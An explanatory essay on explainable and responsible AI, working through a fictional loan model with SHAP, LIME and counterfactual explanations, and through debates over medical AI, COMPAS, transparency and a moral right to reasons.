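# Does responsible AI require explanations, and how can responsibility be measured?

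## What responsible AI, explanation and responsibility mean

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using artificial intelligence so that it meets ethical principles, usually including fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. Governments, companies and researchers have all published lists of such principles. A related field, explainable AI (XAI), develops methods for producing explanations. An explanation is an account of why a model produced an output, or of how the model works in general, that a given person can understand. The two fields overlap because many systems that make important decisions about people use models too complex for anyone to understand by inspecting them.

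### The six principles

Definitions of responsible AI vary. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (Baker and Xiang, 2023) describes it as the principles by which people develop, deploy and use AI to comply with legal and ethical standards, which the paper notes differ by region. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) defines a responsible AI system as one that ensures auditability and accountability during its design, development and use, in line with its specifications and the regulation of its field. It uses "trustworthy AI" for the wider programme, which includes technical requirements such as robustness and explainability. Much of the literature treats the two terms as synonyms.

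Baker and Xiang went through 18 sources to find out which principles the lists share. Four were academic frameworks, eight came from government and political bodies (Australia, China, the EU, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, the UK and the US) and six came from companies (Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung). The table gives their count and summarizes their definitions.

| Principle | What it asks of a system | Academic (of 4) | Government (of 8) | Industry (of 6) |
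|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Equitable treatment, without discrimination | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Robustness | Accuracy across its uses and resilience to attack | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Transparency | Decisions that people can describe and reproduce | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Accountability | Decisions open to justification, appeal and remedy | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Privacy | No leakage of sensitive information | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Safety | No harm to people, societies or environments | 4 | 8 | 4 |

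The sources do agree, but less closely than the numbers make it seem. Baker and Xiang chose them for their reputation, prominence or regional spread, and counted related ideas as well as exact words. For example, only four of the eight government bodies name robustness, while the other four write about reliability. Sources can also use the same word to ask for different things. Amazon wants enough transparency for users to decide whether and how to use a model, Meta's policy focuses on how the company uses data, and Samsung promises transparency only where it does not hurt corporate competitiveness. The sources differ more on accountability. The American, Chinese, Indian, Japanese and Australian texts hold people accountable for AI systems, while the EU and UK texts, as Baker and Xiang read them, hold the AI itself accountable.

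### A bank's loan model

Lending is a common example in this literature, and it also has legal weight. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues list credit scoring that could deny people loans among the high-risk uses under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. In a fictional example, a bank began with a scorecard. Every applicant starts with 20 points, gains 1 point for each £1,000 of annual income, loses 2 points for each £1,000 of existing debt and gains 3 points for each year in the current job. The bank lends to applicants who score 60 or more. The average applicant has an income of £40,000, a debt of £4,000 and four years in the job, and scores 64. One applicant has an income of £30,000, a debt of £10,000 and five years in the job. This applicant scores 45, so the bank refuses the loan.

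The bank later replaces the scorecard with a machine-learning model. A real model might combine hundreds of inputs, but to keep the arithmetic easy to check, suppose this one has learned the scorecard's weights and has also learned to subtract a further 8 points when an applicant has both an income below £35,000 and a debt above £8,000. Nobody wrote that rule, and nobody at the bank knows about it. The staff can only enter an application and see the score. The same applicant now scores 37.

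### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Writers use the terms "responsible AI", "explanation" and "responsibility" loosely. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. In their technical specification, ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. Because this definition depends on the audience, a system may be explainable to a bank's engineers but not to a loan applicant.

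Transparency concerns information about the system as a whole. In the draft of the same specification, ISO/IEC (2025) define it as the communication of appropriate information to relevant stakeholders, and mention performance, limitations, design choices and data sources. The bank could publish all of that and the applicant would still not know why they were refused. Transparency in this sense may or may not include reasons for single decisions. Baker and Xiang's definition, which requires that people be able to describe and reproduce the decisions, is much closer to explainability.

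Interpretability belongs to the model's own structure. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for German firms, reserves the word for models that a person can understand without any explanation method added afterwards. The scorecard is an interpretable model: anyone with a pencil can follow its calculation from start to finish. Open access to a model's parameters does not make it interpretable, since a structure of millions of parameters is, as ISO/IEC note, not usually intelligible. Nor does a simple mathematical form guarantee it. A linear model is a weighted sum, just like the scorecard, but with hundreds or thousands of inputs no user could be expected to grasp why it made a prediction, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*

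For the bank's new model, the applicant needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model is finished. Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as this refusal. A global explanation describes how the model generally arrives at its predictions. It might rank the inputs by how much shuffling each input's values among the applicants increases the model's errors. A short scorecard provides both kinds of explanation.

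The ISO/IEC draft also distinguishes between a *rationale*, the information on which the system based its decision, and a *justification*, information that would suffice for the decision whether or not the system used it. This distinction is important for post-hoc methods, whose explanations may express either one. For example, a loan officer might write that an applicant's income is too low for the bank's lending policy. That could justify the decision and still misdescribe what the model computed. The degree to which an explanation reflects the model's computation is its *faithfulness*.

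### What three methods would tell the applicant

**SHAP.** A feature attribution gives each input a number for its part in a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a feature attribution method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from the average prediction, which is the expected score when the bank knows nothing about the applicant, and ends at the applicant's actual score. It reveals the inputs one by one and records how much the expected score changes at each step. When inputs interact, the size of a change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

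The formula for income is a weighted sum over every possible set of the other inputs, including the empty set. Each term is the expected score given the inputs in that set and income, minus the expected score given the inputs in that set alone. Its weight is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly that set comes before income. If the set has S members and the model has M inputs, that share is S! × (M − S − 1)! / M!. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two.

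On the scorecard, which has no interactions, each contribution is the weight times the applicant's distance from the average. On the new model, the effect of each figure depends on the order in which SHAP reveals them. If the average applicant's figures stand in for those not yet revealed, revealing income before debt lowers the score by 10 points. Revealing it after debt lowers the score by 18, because the hidden 8-point penalty then applies. Each case covers half of the orderings, so income's contribution is the mean, −14. Debt's contribution is the mean of −12 and −20, which is −16.

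| | Applicant | Average | Contribution, scorecard | Contribution, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | | 64 | 64 |
| Income | £30,000 | £40,000 | −10 | −14 |
| Debt | £10,000 | £4,000 | −12 | −16 |
| Years in job | 5 | 4 | +3 | +3 |
| Score | | | 45 | 37 |

The applicant would learn from SHAP that debt counted most against the application, income nearly as much, and time in the job slightly in its favour. The column adds up exactly to the score, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have this property and two others: an absent input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when a change to the model makes that input matter more. The applicant would not learn how to get the loan, though. Paying the debt down to the average of £4,000 would lift the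 score to 57, which still fails.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Three inputs form eight possible sets, and thirty form more than a billion. Software therefore estimates the values from samples, often assuming that the inputs are independent of one another, although inputs such as income and debt seldom are.

Ribeiro and colleagues' own method, local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME), replaces the complicated model with a simple one that holds only near a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case (for a text, by deleting words; for a loan application, by changing the figures) and runs the complicated model on each copy to get a score. It then fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The fit balances the simple model's error near the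 case against its complexity.

The penalty applies to every case close to the applicant's figures, so LIME would find the underlying weights of about 1 point for each extra £1,000 of income, 2 points for each £1,000 less debt and 3 points for each further year in the job. The applicant would see whether each input raises or lowers the score, and by how much. But the answer depends on what counts as close. A copy of the applicant with an income of £36,000 avoids the penalty and scores 51, a gain of 14 points for £6,000, so a neighbourhood wide enough to include such copies would make income seem to matter more. Ribeiro and colleagues state that faithfulness near one case does not imply faithfulness to the whole model. They also warn that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

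A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the approach for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The refused applicant's income comes from their example, in which the bank denied a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. The same is true of the bank's new model, where raising the income to £45,000 with everything else unchanged removes the penalty and brings the score to exactly 60.

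A debt of £2,500 would also have been enough, as would an income of £35,000 with a debt of £5,000. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) define the search for a counterfactual as minimising both the gap between the new score and the desired one and the distance between the new input and the original. The smallest change depends on how we choose to measure that distance. In pounds, the smallest single change is to the debt, but for someone expecting a promotion, it may be to the income. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that it will often be more helpful to give a person several different counterfactuals, chosen according to what that person can change.

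A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant. The bank can establish this by querying the model from outside, and the counterfactual doesn't reveal the model's weights or the hidden penalty. Wachter and colleagues judge explanations by whether they help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, and see what would have to change for a better result.

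### Two things called responsibility

Suppose the applicant reads that a debt of £2,500 would have been low enough for approval, and replies that the debt *is* £2,500. A credit bureau's file still lists a loan that the applicant paid off last year. Who is responsible for the refusal is a separate question from whether the bank practises responsible AI, although both use the word "responsible".

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, find four meanings in it:

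- *Causal responsibility*: A was a cause of O. Their suggested test is whether A was a necessary element in a set of conditions sufficient for O. The wrong file passes, since the applicant's other figures and the bank's model would not have produced a refusal without it. The model passes as well.
- *Role-responsibility*: A has tasks or duties that come with a role, as the bank's data team may have a duty to check the files it buys.
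- *Legal liability*: the law can make A pay compensation or suffer punishment for O. For negligence, A must have owed a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must fall within the scope of the duty.
- *Moral responsibility*: A caused O voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame requires in addition that A fell short of a moral duty or of an expected standard of care.

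Being a cause is necessary for liability and moral responsibility but not sufficient for either. On this scheme, the loan model can be responsible only in the sense of causing the refusal and having tasks. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot bear legal or moral responsibility because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. Anyone who wants to hold "the AI itself" accountable, as some of the government texts apparently do, must mean something weaker by "accountable".

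Porter and colleagues connect responsible AI with role-responsibility, which is forward-looking and concerns how people should do their work so that the systems they build and run do good and avoid unjustified harm. In this sense, "responsible" describes a quality of a system or an organisation, and the six principles define that quality. Answerability for an outcome is backward-looking and concerns the people and organisations behind something that has already happened.

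Responsibility as a quality and responsibility as answerability need different measures. Assessing the quality means comparing a system's behaviour over many cases, or an organisation's practices over time, with the principles of responsible AI. One such measure is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the bank refuses. Assessing answerability means working out what part each actor played in a single outcome. The bank's overall record can't settle this, since a bank with an excellent record may still have to answer for a particular refusal and a careless one may have had no part in a particular harm. Porter and colleagues' causal test gives only a yes or a no for each actor, although they accept that fault often comes in degrees. Quantifying how far the bureau, the data team or the model was responsible requires a further theory of how much each cause contributes to an outcome.

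## The claim that responsible AI is impossible without explanations

Many frameworks treat explainability as one of several principles of responsible AI, often as part of transparency. Baker and Xiang, by contrast, identified six principles that their sources share, reviewed research on explanation methods, and concluded that explainability is the foundation of all six. They claim that "it would not be possible for [responsible AI] to exist without it". If they are right, the bank cannot use its new loan model responsibly until somebody can explain it, however well it performs.

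### Four senses of "require"

To say that responsible AI requires explanations can mean four things, and a different kind of objection defeats each of them.

- *By definition*: explaining is part of what the word means. If "transparent" means "able to explain its decisions", then a model that nobody can explain is not transparent, and no experiment could show otherwise. But the requirement disappears for anyone who defines the word differently.
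- *As a means*: people cannot give a system the property without using explanations. A single system that has the property, and whose developers never used an explanation, refutes this.
- *As evidence*: a system might have the property, but nobody could establish that without an explanation. Another reliable test refutes this.
- *As something owed*: a person affected by a decision has a claim to the reasons for it. Good performance doesn't cancel the claim. The refused applicant may deserve a reason even if the refusal was correct.

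Baker and Xiang do not separate these senses, and their premises draw on different ones.

| Principle | Baker and Xiang's premise | Sense of "require" it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Developers must identify bias before they can correct it, and explanations reveal bias | Means and evidence |
| Robustness | Explanations help developers to check, measure and improve a model's consistency and its resistance to attack | Means and evidence |
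| Transparency | A transparent model must provide explanations that its users understand | Definition |
| Accountability | A model must justify its decisions so that people can audit them, appeal against them and settle liability | Definition, and something owed |
| Privacy | Protecting data makes models more opaque, and explanations keep those models transparent and accountable | None for privacy itself |
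| Safety | Explanations let experts find risks and judge whether to rely on a decision | Means and evidence |

The transparency premise is true under Baker and Xiang's definition of transparency but not under the ISO/IEC definition, which the bank could satisfy by publishing information about the system as a whole. The accountability premise also depends on how accountability is defined. If the bank's managers are accountable, rather than the model, they must justify the refusal, and they might try to do so by pointing to the model's record.

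Privacy fits the thesis least well. Baker and Xiang call the connection indirect. One of their examples is federated learning, in which several hospitals each train a model on their own patients' records and share only the models. Researchers could still produce useful explanations for a model built this way. This shows that privacy is compatible with explanation, but not that privacy requires it. Baker and Xiang also report a few studies in which attackers were slightly more successful at reconstructing training images or copying a model when the system provided explanations.

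### From helpful to necessary

For fairness, robustness and safety, the argument rests on studies in which explanations helped. No number of such studies can show that explanations are necessary, just as curing a hundred patients with one antibiotic would not show that no other drug cures the infection. To prove necessity for any one of these properties, Baker and Xiang would have to rule out every other way to achieve it. A critic needs only one counterexample, a system that really has the property although nobody relied on an explanation to produce or confirm it.

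In some of Baker and Xiang's own examples, researchers measured a model's safety or fairness before using explanations. One study measured how much the performance of three traffic-sign classifiers fell when the camera had a broken lens, ice or dead pixels. A model based on the AlexNet network did best under most of these faults. After the tests had identified this model as safer, the researchers applied LIME. Its explanations suggested that AlexNet used features spread over more of the image, so a defect was less likely to hide them all. Similarly, a framework for auditing medical diagnosis first calculated prediction errors for patients of different sex, ethnicity and insurance status, then used explanations to examine those errors.

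A defender of the thesis could make the more modest claim that developers of high-stakes systems need explanations in practice, because an explanation may reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. This claim allows that other kinds of evidence are possible in principle. The best-known case for it and a well-known argument against it both come from medicine.

### London's argument from medicine

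In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that a general requirement of explainability in medicine is unfounded and potentially harmful. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) recounts and then replies to his argument, part of which compares opaque models with ordinary treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. The justification for these prescriptions is evidence that patients benefit.

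London adds that plausible theories have done damage. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Most drugs that look promising in theory also fail, and about nine in ten of those that enter development never win approval. Doctors' own judgements are not always open to inspection either, because when a patient differs from the people in the trials, the doctor adjusts the treatment using associations that colleagues cannot see and might not share. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing of results matters more than an account of how they come about.

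Requiring explanations can also harm patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a cancer, and that an opaque model would detect 950 of the cases and a readable model 900. A hospital that insists on the readable model would miss 50 more cancers. Unless some other benefit makes up for such losses, London writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". London proposes instead that each system be licensed only for the specific tasks at which tests have shown it to be accurate. Developers would check it on data from varied settings and compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health, and hospitals would continue to audit it once it was in use.

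Lithium is a good counterexample to the idea that responsible practice always needs an explanation of how something works, whether as a means or as evidence, but it is a weaker one to the idea that people are owed reasons. A doctor who prescribes lithium can tell the patient that it has helped others with the same condition, which is a reason for the prescription even though it leaves out the mechanism. If the bank told the refused applicant that its model has predicted defaults well in the past, the applicant would learn nothing about what counted against them. People may also feel more strongly that they are owed reasons in some settings than in others. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than elsewhere.

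Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems outright, but they point out that it leaves open whether doctors should prefer an interpretable system when they have the choice.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes. The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. They compared several kinds of model by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86, while logistic regression,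 which turns a weighted sum of the patient's features into a probability, reached 0.77.

Another of the methods produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) later gave another reason, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had been keeping them alive.

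Nobody had found the asthma rule inside the neural network, but the researchers inferred that the network had learned it because the less accurate rule-based system had. They knew how to repair this problem, for example by deleting the asthma feature or retraining the network without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, so the network would have recommended against admitting them. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, but as a single visible weight that they could change.

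Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a more flexible kind of readable model. It computes a patient's risk score as

baseline + a term for each feature + a term for each of a few pairs of features.

Each single-feature term is a curve that shows a doctor how the score changes with, say, age or temperature. Each pair term is a heat map. The scores are log odds, so the model adds the terms together before converting the total into a probability. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and a term worth +1 raises the risk to about 23%.

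The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and included 46 features for each patient. On the 4,352 patients set aside for testing, the readable model scored an AUC of 0.857. Two less readable methods, LogitBoost and random forests, scored 0.849 and 0.846, and logistic regression scored 0.843. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but Caruana and colleagues put the 1990s networks about 0.02 ahead of logistic regression on these data, which would make them roughly level with the readable model.

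The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, and anyone looking at its curves could see it. The curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because, as Caruana explained in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the rule-based system had not learned a rule about it. Reading one model was therefore an unreliable way to find out what another had learned.

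People who saw the error still did not know the correct figure. The simplest repair is to set the asthma term to zero, as *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) does with a tool it presents for editing such models. The edited model gives asthmatic patients an average risk. The paper calls this a conservative edit, since their risk without special treatment is arguably higher than average. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, in which developers add a missing feature closely correlated with asthma and retrain the model. The new model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk.

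London replies that the model was right about the question its data could answer. If a hospital wants to know which patients are most likely to die *given the care they normally receive*, asthmatic patients really are at lower risk. If it wants to know who would die *without* that care, the data are a poor guide for every patient, because each outcome reflects some treatment that the records leave out. London takes the case to show why it is important to work out which decisions a dataset can support, test the model on those decisions and use it for nothing else. London also warns that a readable model can encourage people to mistake associations for causes. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their own curves, which would change if they added or removed a correlated feature.

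London is right about the data, but that does not fully answer the case. The project was meant to decide whom to admit, which could not be determined from the data, and the researchers did not notice this problem until they read the rule. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed it, because those patients had received the same care. The trials that London recommends might have exposed it, but possibly only after asthmatic patients had come to harm. The readable rule revealed the problem earlier, with little effort or risk. But a doctor could also have found it by asking how treatment had affected the outcomes, or simply by comparing the death rates of patients with and without asthma. So the case supports the modest claim that explanations reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't show that only explanations can do so.

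### Whether readable models cost accuracy

London's charge of lethal prejudice assumes that readable models are less accurate. Baker and Xiang similarly say that simple models are often limited in performance, which is why they rely heavily on post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME. Rudin (2018) disputes this assumption in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on properly prepared structured data with meaningful features, such as age, income or number of past offences.

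The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

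The two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. The short model is also less prone to clerical error because it needs fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

An algorithm found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

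λ is the amount of accuracy the analyst would give up to make the model one rule shorter. Suppose that λ is 0.01, that a list of five rules misclassifies 30% of cases and that a list of three misclassifies 31%. The longer list scores 0.35 and the shorter one 0.34, so the algorithm chooses the shorter. The analyst can see exactly how much accuracy is lost by using the shorter list, which here is one percentage point.

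Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results improved accuracy more, because it led the team to errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. The most accurate models they found were simple ones built by repeating this process.

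These examples show only that there isn't always a trade-off. COMPAS is a limited test, because experts designed it by hand and, as Rudin notes, it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. We can infer little from its equal performance about how a short list of rules would compare with a neural network trained on medical images. For such images, Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages and argues only that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into it. Rudin also concedes that interpretable models can take more computation, expertise and analysts' time. Rudin puts forward two policies that fit this evidence. One would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would oblige anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same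 task. Under either policy, developers would have to measure whether interpretability reduces accuracy on their task.

Hatherley and colleagues cite Rudin, but their main reply to London is that a diagnosis benefits a patient only if somebody acts on it. This holds even if the readable model is less accurate. They cite research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is more common among users who are experts in the field, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque. Many doctors would meet all three conditions.

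The cancer example shows how this could reverse London's calculation. If doctors act on 80% of the opaque model's correct detections, 760 of the 1,000 patients get treatment. If they act on 95% of the readable model's correct detections, 855 do. The opaque model then leads to more patients being treated only if doctors act on more than 90% of its correct detections. These percentages are invented, and the real ones would vary with the task and the hospital. Hatherley and colleagues draw on studies of how people use algorithms, not on a trial in which patients did better with a less accurate but readable system. They accept that black boxes could bring medicine substantial benefits, but conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy is as unjustified as the blanket preference for simplicity that London criticizes.

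On this argument, explanations improve health only if doctors are reluctant to follow advice they don't understand, and only if explanations lead them to follow good advice more often without also leading them to follow bad advice. The argument has little force for a system that acts without a doctor.

### Objections to the requirement itself

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is the right thing to ask for. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. Requiring it, on this view, treats one possible solution as the problem itself and leads people to overlook other solutions. The objection is strong against the premises about fairness, robustness and safety, where explanations are supposed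 to serve a further goal, but weaker where a person wants the reasons themselves.

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, reach a similar position. They distinguish justifying a tool from justifying its use, and hold that the use can be justified even if the tool is not explainable. Doctors prescribe lithium on the same principle. The paper adds that being explainable doesn't make a system trustworthy, and that much of what makes AI fair or unfair lies outside the model, in who takes part in a project, how they frame the problem and where the data come from. Explaining the model's calculations could not settle those questions.

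People can understand a system and still not trust it. In England, a simple algorithm set students' exam grades partly from their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. Jessica Newman recounts in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* that students protested once they learned how it worked. She thinks explanations may be necessary for trust but are unlikely to be sufficient without testing, independent audits and ways of holding people liable. The explanation was still useful to the students, because knowing the grounds for their grades gave them something specific to object to.

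Scott Robbins, another philosopher, objects that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether an AI system made it. A loan refusal may call for reasons whether a person or an AI system decides, while many low-risk uses of AI need none. Robbins also argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which grounds for the decision are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this could program those grounds directly, without machine learning. The pneumonia case suggests that this last step is too strong. The researchers could recognise a dangerous rule when they saw it, although they could not have written down in advance everything that a good model should take into account.

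Robbins's main point fits well with the idea that explanations are owed, because it ties the obligation to what is at stake for a person. But there may be cases in which nobody can give the explanation in time. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search. The explainer knows N connected concepts and shares K of them with the listener. To explain an unfamiliar concept, the explainer must find a shared one and build a path from it, without knowing in advance which concepts are shared. If every concept connects to every other, the search takes N / (K + 1) attempts on average. With 100 concepts, that is 10 attempts if the two share nine concepts and 50 if they share one. Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that they share less than they had hoped. Both can therefore reasonably give up before they reach an explanation that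 exists, even if they are honest and want to succeed.

Truong and colleagues infer that people will sometimes have to trust an AI system because no explanation is available. They regard trust as a poor substitute for explanation, and a dangerous one when language models can produce persuasive but spurious explanations. Their result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing people, and it concerns conveying an unfamiliar concept. The refused loan applicant may need much less, because anyone who knows what a debt is can understand that a debt of £2,500 would have been low enough.

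## Transparency: disclosure about a system and reasons for a decision

Explanations are part of transparency only if the word means, as it does for Baker and Xiang, that people can describe and reproduce a system's decisions. They observe that most earlier researchers already valued explanation methods for making AI more transparent. But if transparency means disclosing information about the system, such as its training data, test results, limits and intended uses, a company can be transparent without ever explaining a decision. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers largely on what they publish about their models, uses the word in this second sense.

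### Documents without reasons, and reasons without documents

Suppose the bank publishes a thorough description of its new loan model. The bank reports that it trained the model on 200,000 past loans and tested it on 20,000 others. The model would have refused 1,800 (10%) of the 18,000 test loans that borrowers had repaid. Few of the borrowers were self-employed, so the bank warns that scores for self-employed applicants are less reliable. Staff may use the model only for personal loans of up to £20,000.

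A regulator could learn a lot from this description, but the refused applicant could read all of it and still not know why they scored 37. It lists debt as an input but gives the applicant no reason to suspect that the bank has the wrong figure.

With the old scorecard, publishing the rules would have been enough, because the applicant could have entered the true debt of £2,500, got a score of 60 and realised that something had gone wrong. So disclosing how a model works also gives people the reasons for its decisions, but only if they can follow its calculation.

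Now suppose the bank publishes nothing, but it writes to every applicant it refuses. The letter lists the income, debt and years in the job that the bank used, and states that a debt of £2,500 would have been low enough for approval. The applicant sees the mistake, gets the credit bureau to correct its file and applies again. But the applicant can't find out how often the model refuses people who would have repaid, or whether anyone tested it on people in similar work. A consumer group that collected hundreds of these letters couldn't calculate that rate either, because nobody knows which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

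| What someone might want to know | Published description | Letter with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bank use the right figures about me? | No | Yes |
| What would have changed the decision? | No | Yes |
| How often does the model refuse people who would repay? | Yes, on the test loans | No |
| For whom are its scores less reliable? | Yes | No |
| For which loans may staff use it? | Yes | No |

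Both definitions of transparency are acceptable, so asking who needs which information is more useful than choosing between them. A regulator deciding whether the bank may use the model mostly needs a description of the model. The refused applicant needs the reasons for the refusal, though whether the bank is obliged to give them is a separate question.

### A moral right to reasons

One argument for such a right is that other rights are of little use without it. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that people who cannot see how a decision was made cannot tell whether it was justified, detect an error or discrimination, or challenge it. Without reasons, the refused applicant could ask the bank to look again, but would not know that the debt counted and so could not dispute it.

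Reasons also help people who decide not to complain. BEUC cites a ruling in which the EU's highest court held that people need enough information to judge whether there is any point in going to court. If the debt really were £10,000, the letter would spare the applicant a hopeless appeal.

Under this argument, the right to reasons is only as strong as the interests it serves, so someone who could neither contest the decision nor do anything differently next time would have no claim to reasons. A second argument, from respect, would still apply to that person. It holds that giving people reasons treats them as autonomous and worthy of dignity. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) describes this argument before it argues against explanations of AI decisions. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw writes that coercion without reasons "denies our moral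 agency and our political standing". A supreme court gives reasons even though nobody can appeal against its judgment, and the losing side can at least criticise those reasons in public.

However, a bank doesn't coerce anyone by declining to lend, and the applicant can try another bank. The argument from respect seems stronger when a welfare office stops someone's benefits, or when every lender relies on the same credit score, so the applicant can't go elsewhere. Legal systems also don't always require reasons. Juries give none, and the law relies on their deliberations to restrain their judgement.

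### The case against explainability

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four purposes that reasons serve in law: improving the decision, helping people to contest it, respecting human agency and strengthening the decision maker's authority. They conclude that explanations of AI decisions, when addressed to the people affected, only strengthen the decision maker's authority, and that this is dangerous.

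Their first objection is that a duty to give reasons doesn't change how a model decides, as it does with a judge. Judges who must justify a ruling work more slowly and carefully, and worry about what colleagues and higher courts will think. A loan model has no reputation to protect, and it calculates the score in the same way whether or not another program later explains it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that the duty might influence the people who design and use the model, but think the effect is probably weaker.

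BEUC expects a stronger effect, arguing that companies will avoid discriminatory criteria if they may have to reveal them. Neither paper measures the effect. The pneumonia researchers rejected a model after reading the rules that another model had learned, so explanations can change what developers do. But they were inspecting a whole model before anyone used it, rather than writing to patients about individual decisions.

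On contesting decisions, the paper argues that methods such as SHAP and LIME produce clues from which an expert must work out the real cause. Many people would understand little from a chart of feature importance, and some struggle even with a bar chart. They would need an expert to interpret it, and would then be trusting the expert. This objection is much weaker against a counterfactual explanation such as "A debt of £2,500 would have been low enough", which needs no chart. Experiments are still needed to test whether explanations improve people's understanding in practice.

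The paper's point about conflicting interests is harder to answer. The applicant wants to overturn the decision, while the bank chooses what to explain. The bank could truthfully write that an income of £45,000 would have been enough and leave out the debt. That explanation would be easy to understand, but the applicant might then look for a better-paid job instead of contesting the decision, and never discover the wrong entry in the credit file. Requiring the bank to list every figure that went into the score would prevent this, at least for a model with few inputs. With hundreds of inputs, the list would be too long to be useful unless the bank picked out the figures that mattered, and it would then be choosing what to explain again.

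Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a machine can show respect by acknowledging a person's agency, although they leave the philosophical question open. This doubt matters less if the bank gives the reasons. Its managers chose to use the model and act on its scores, so they owe the applicant an explanation, even if software helps them write it.

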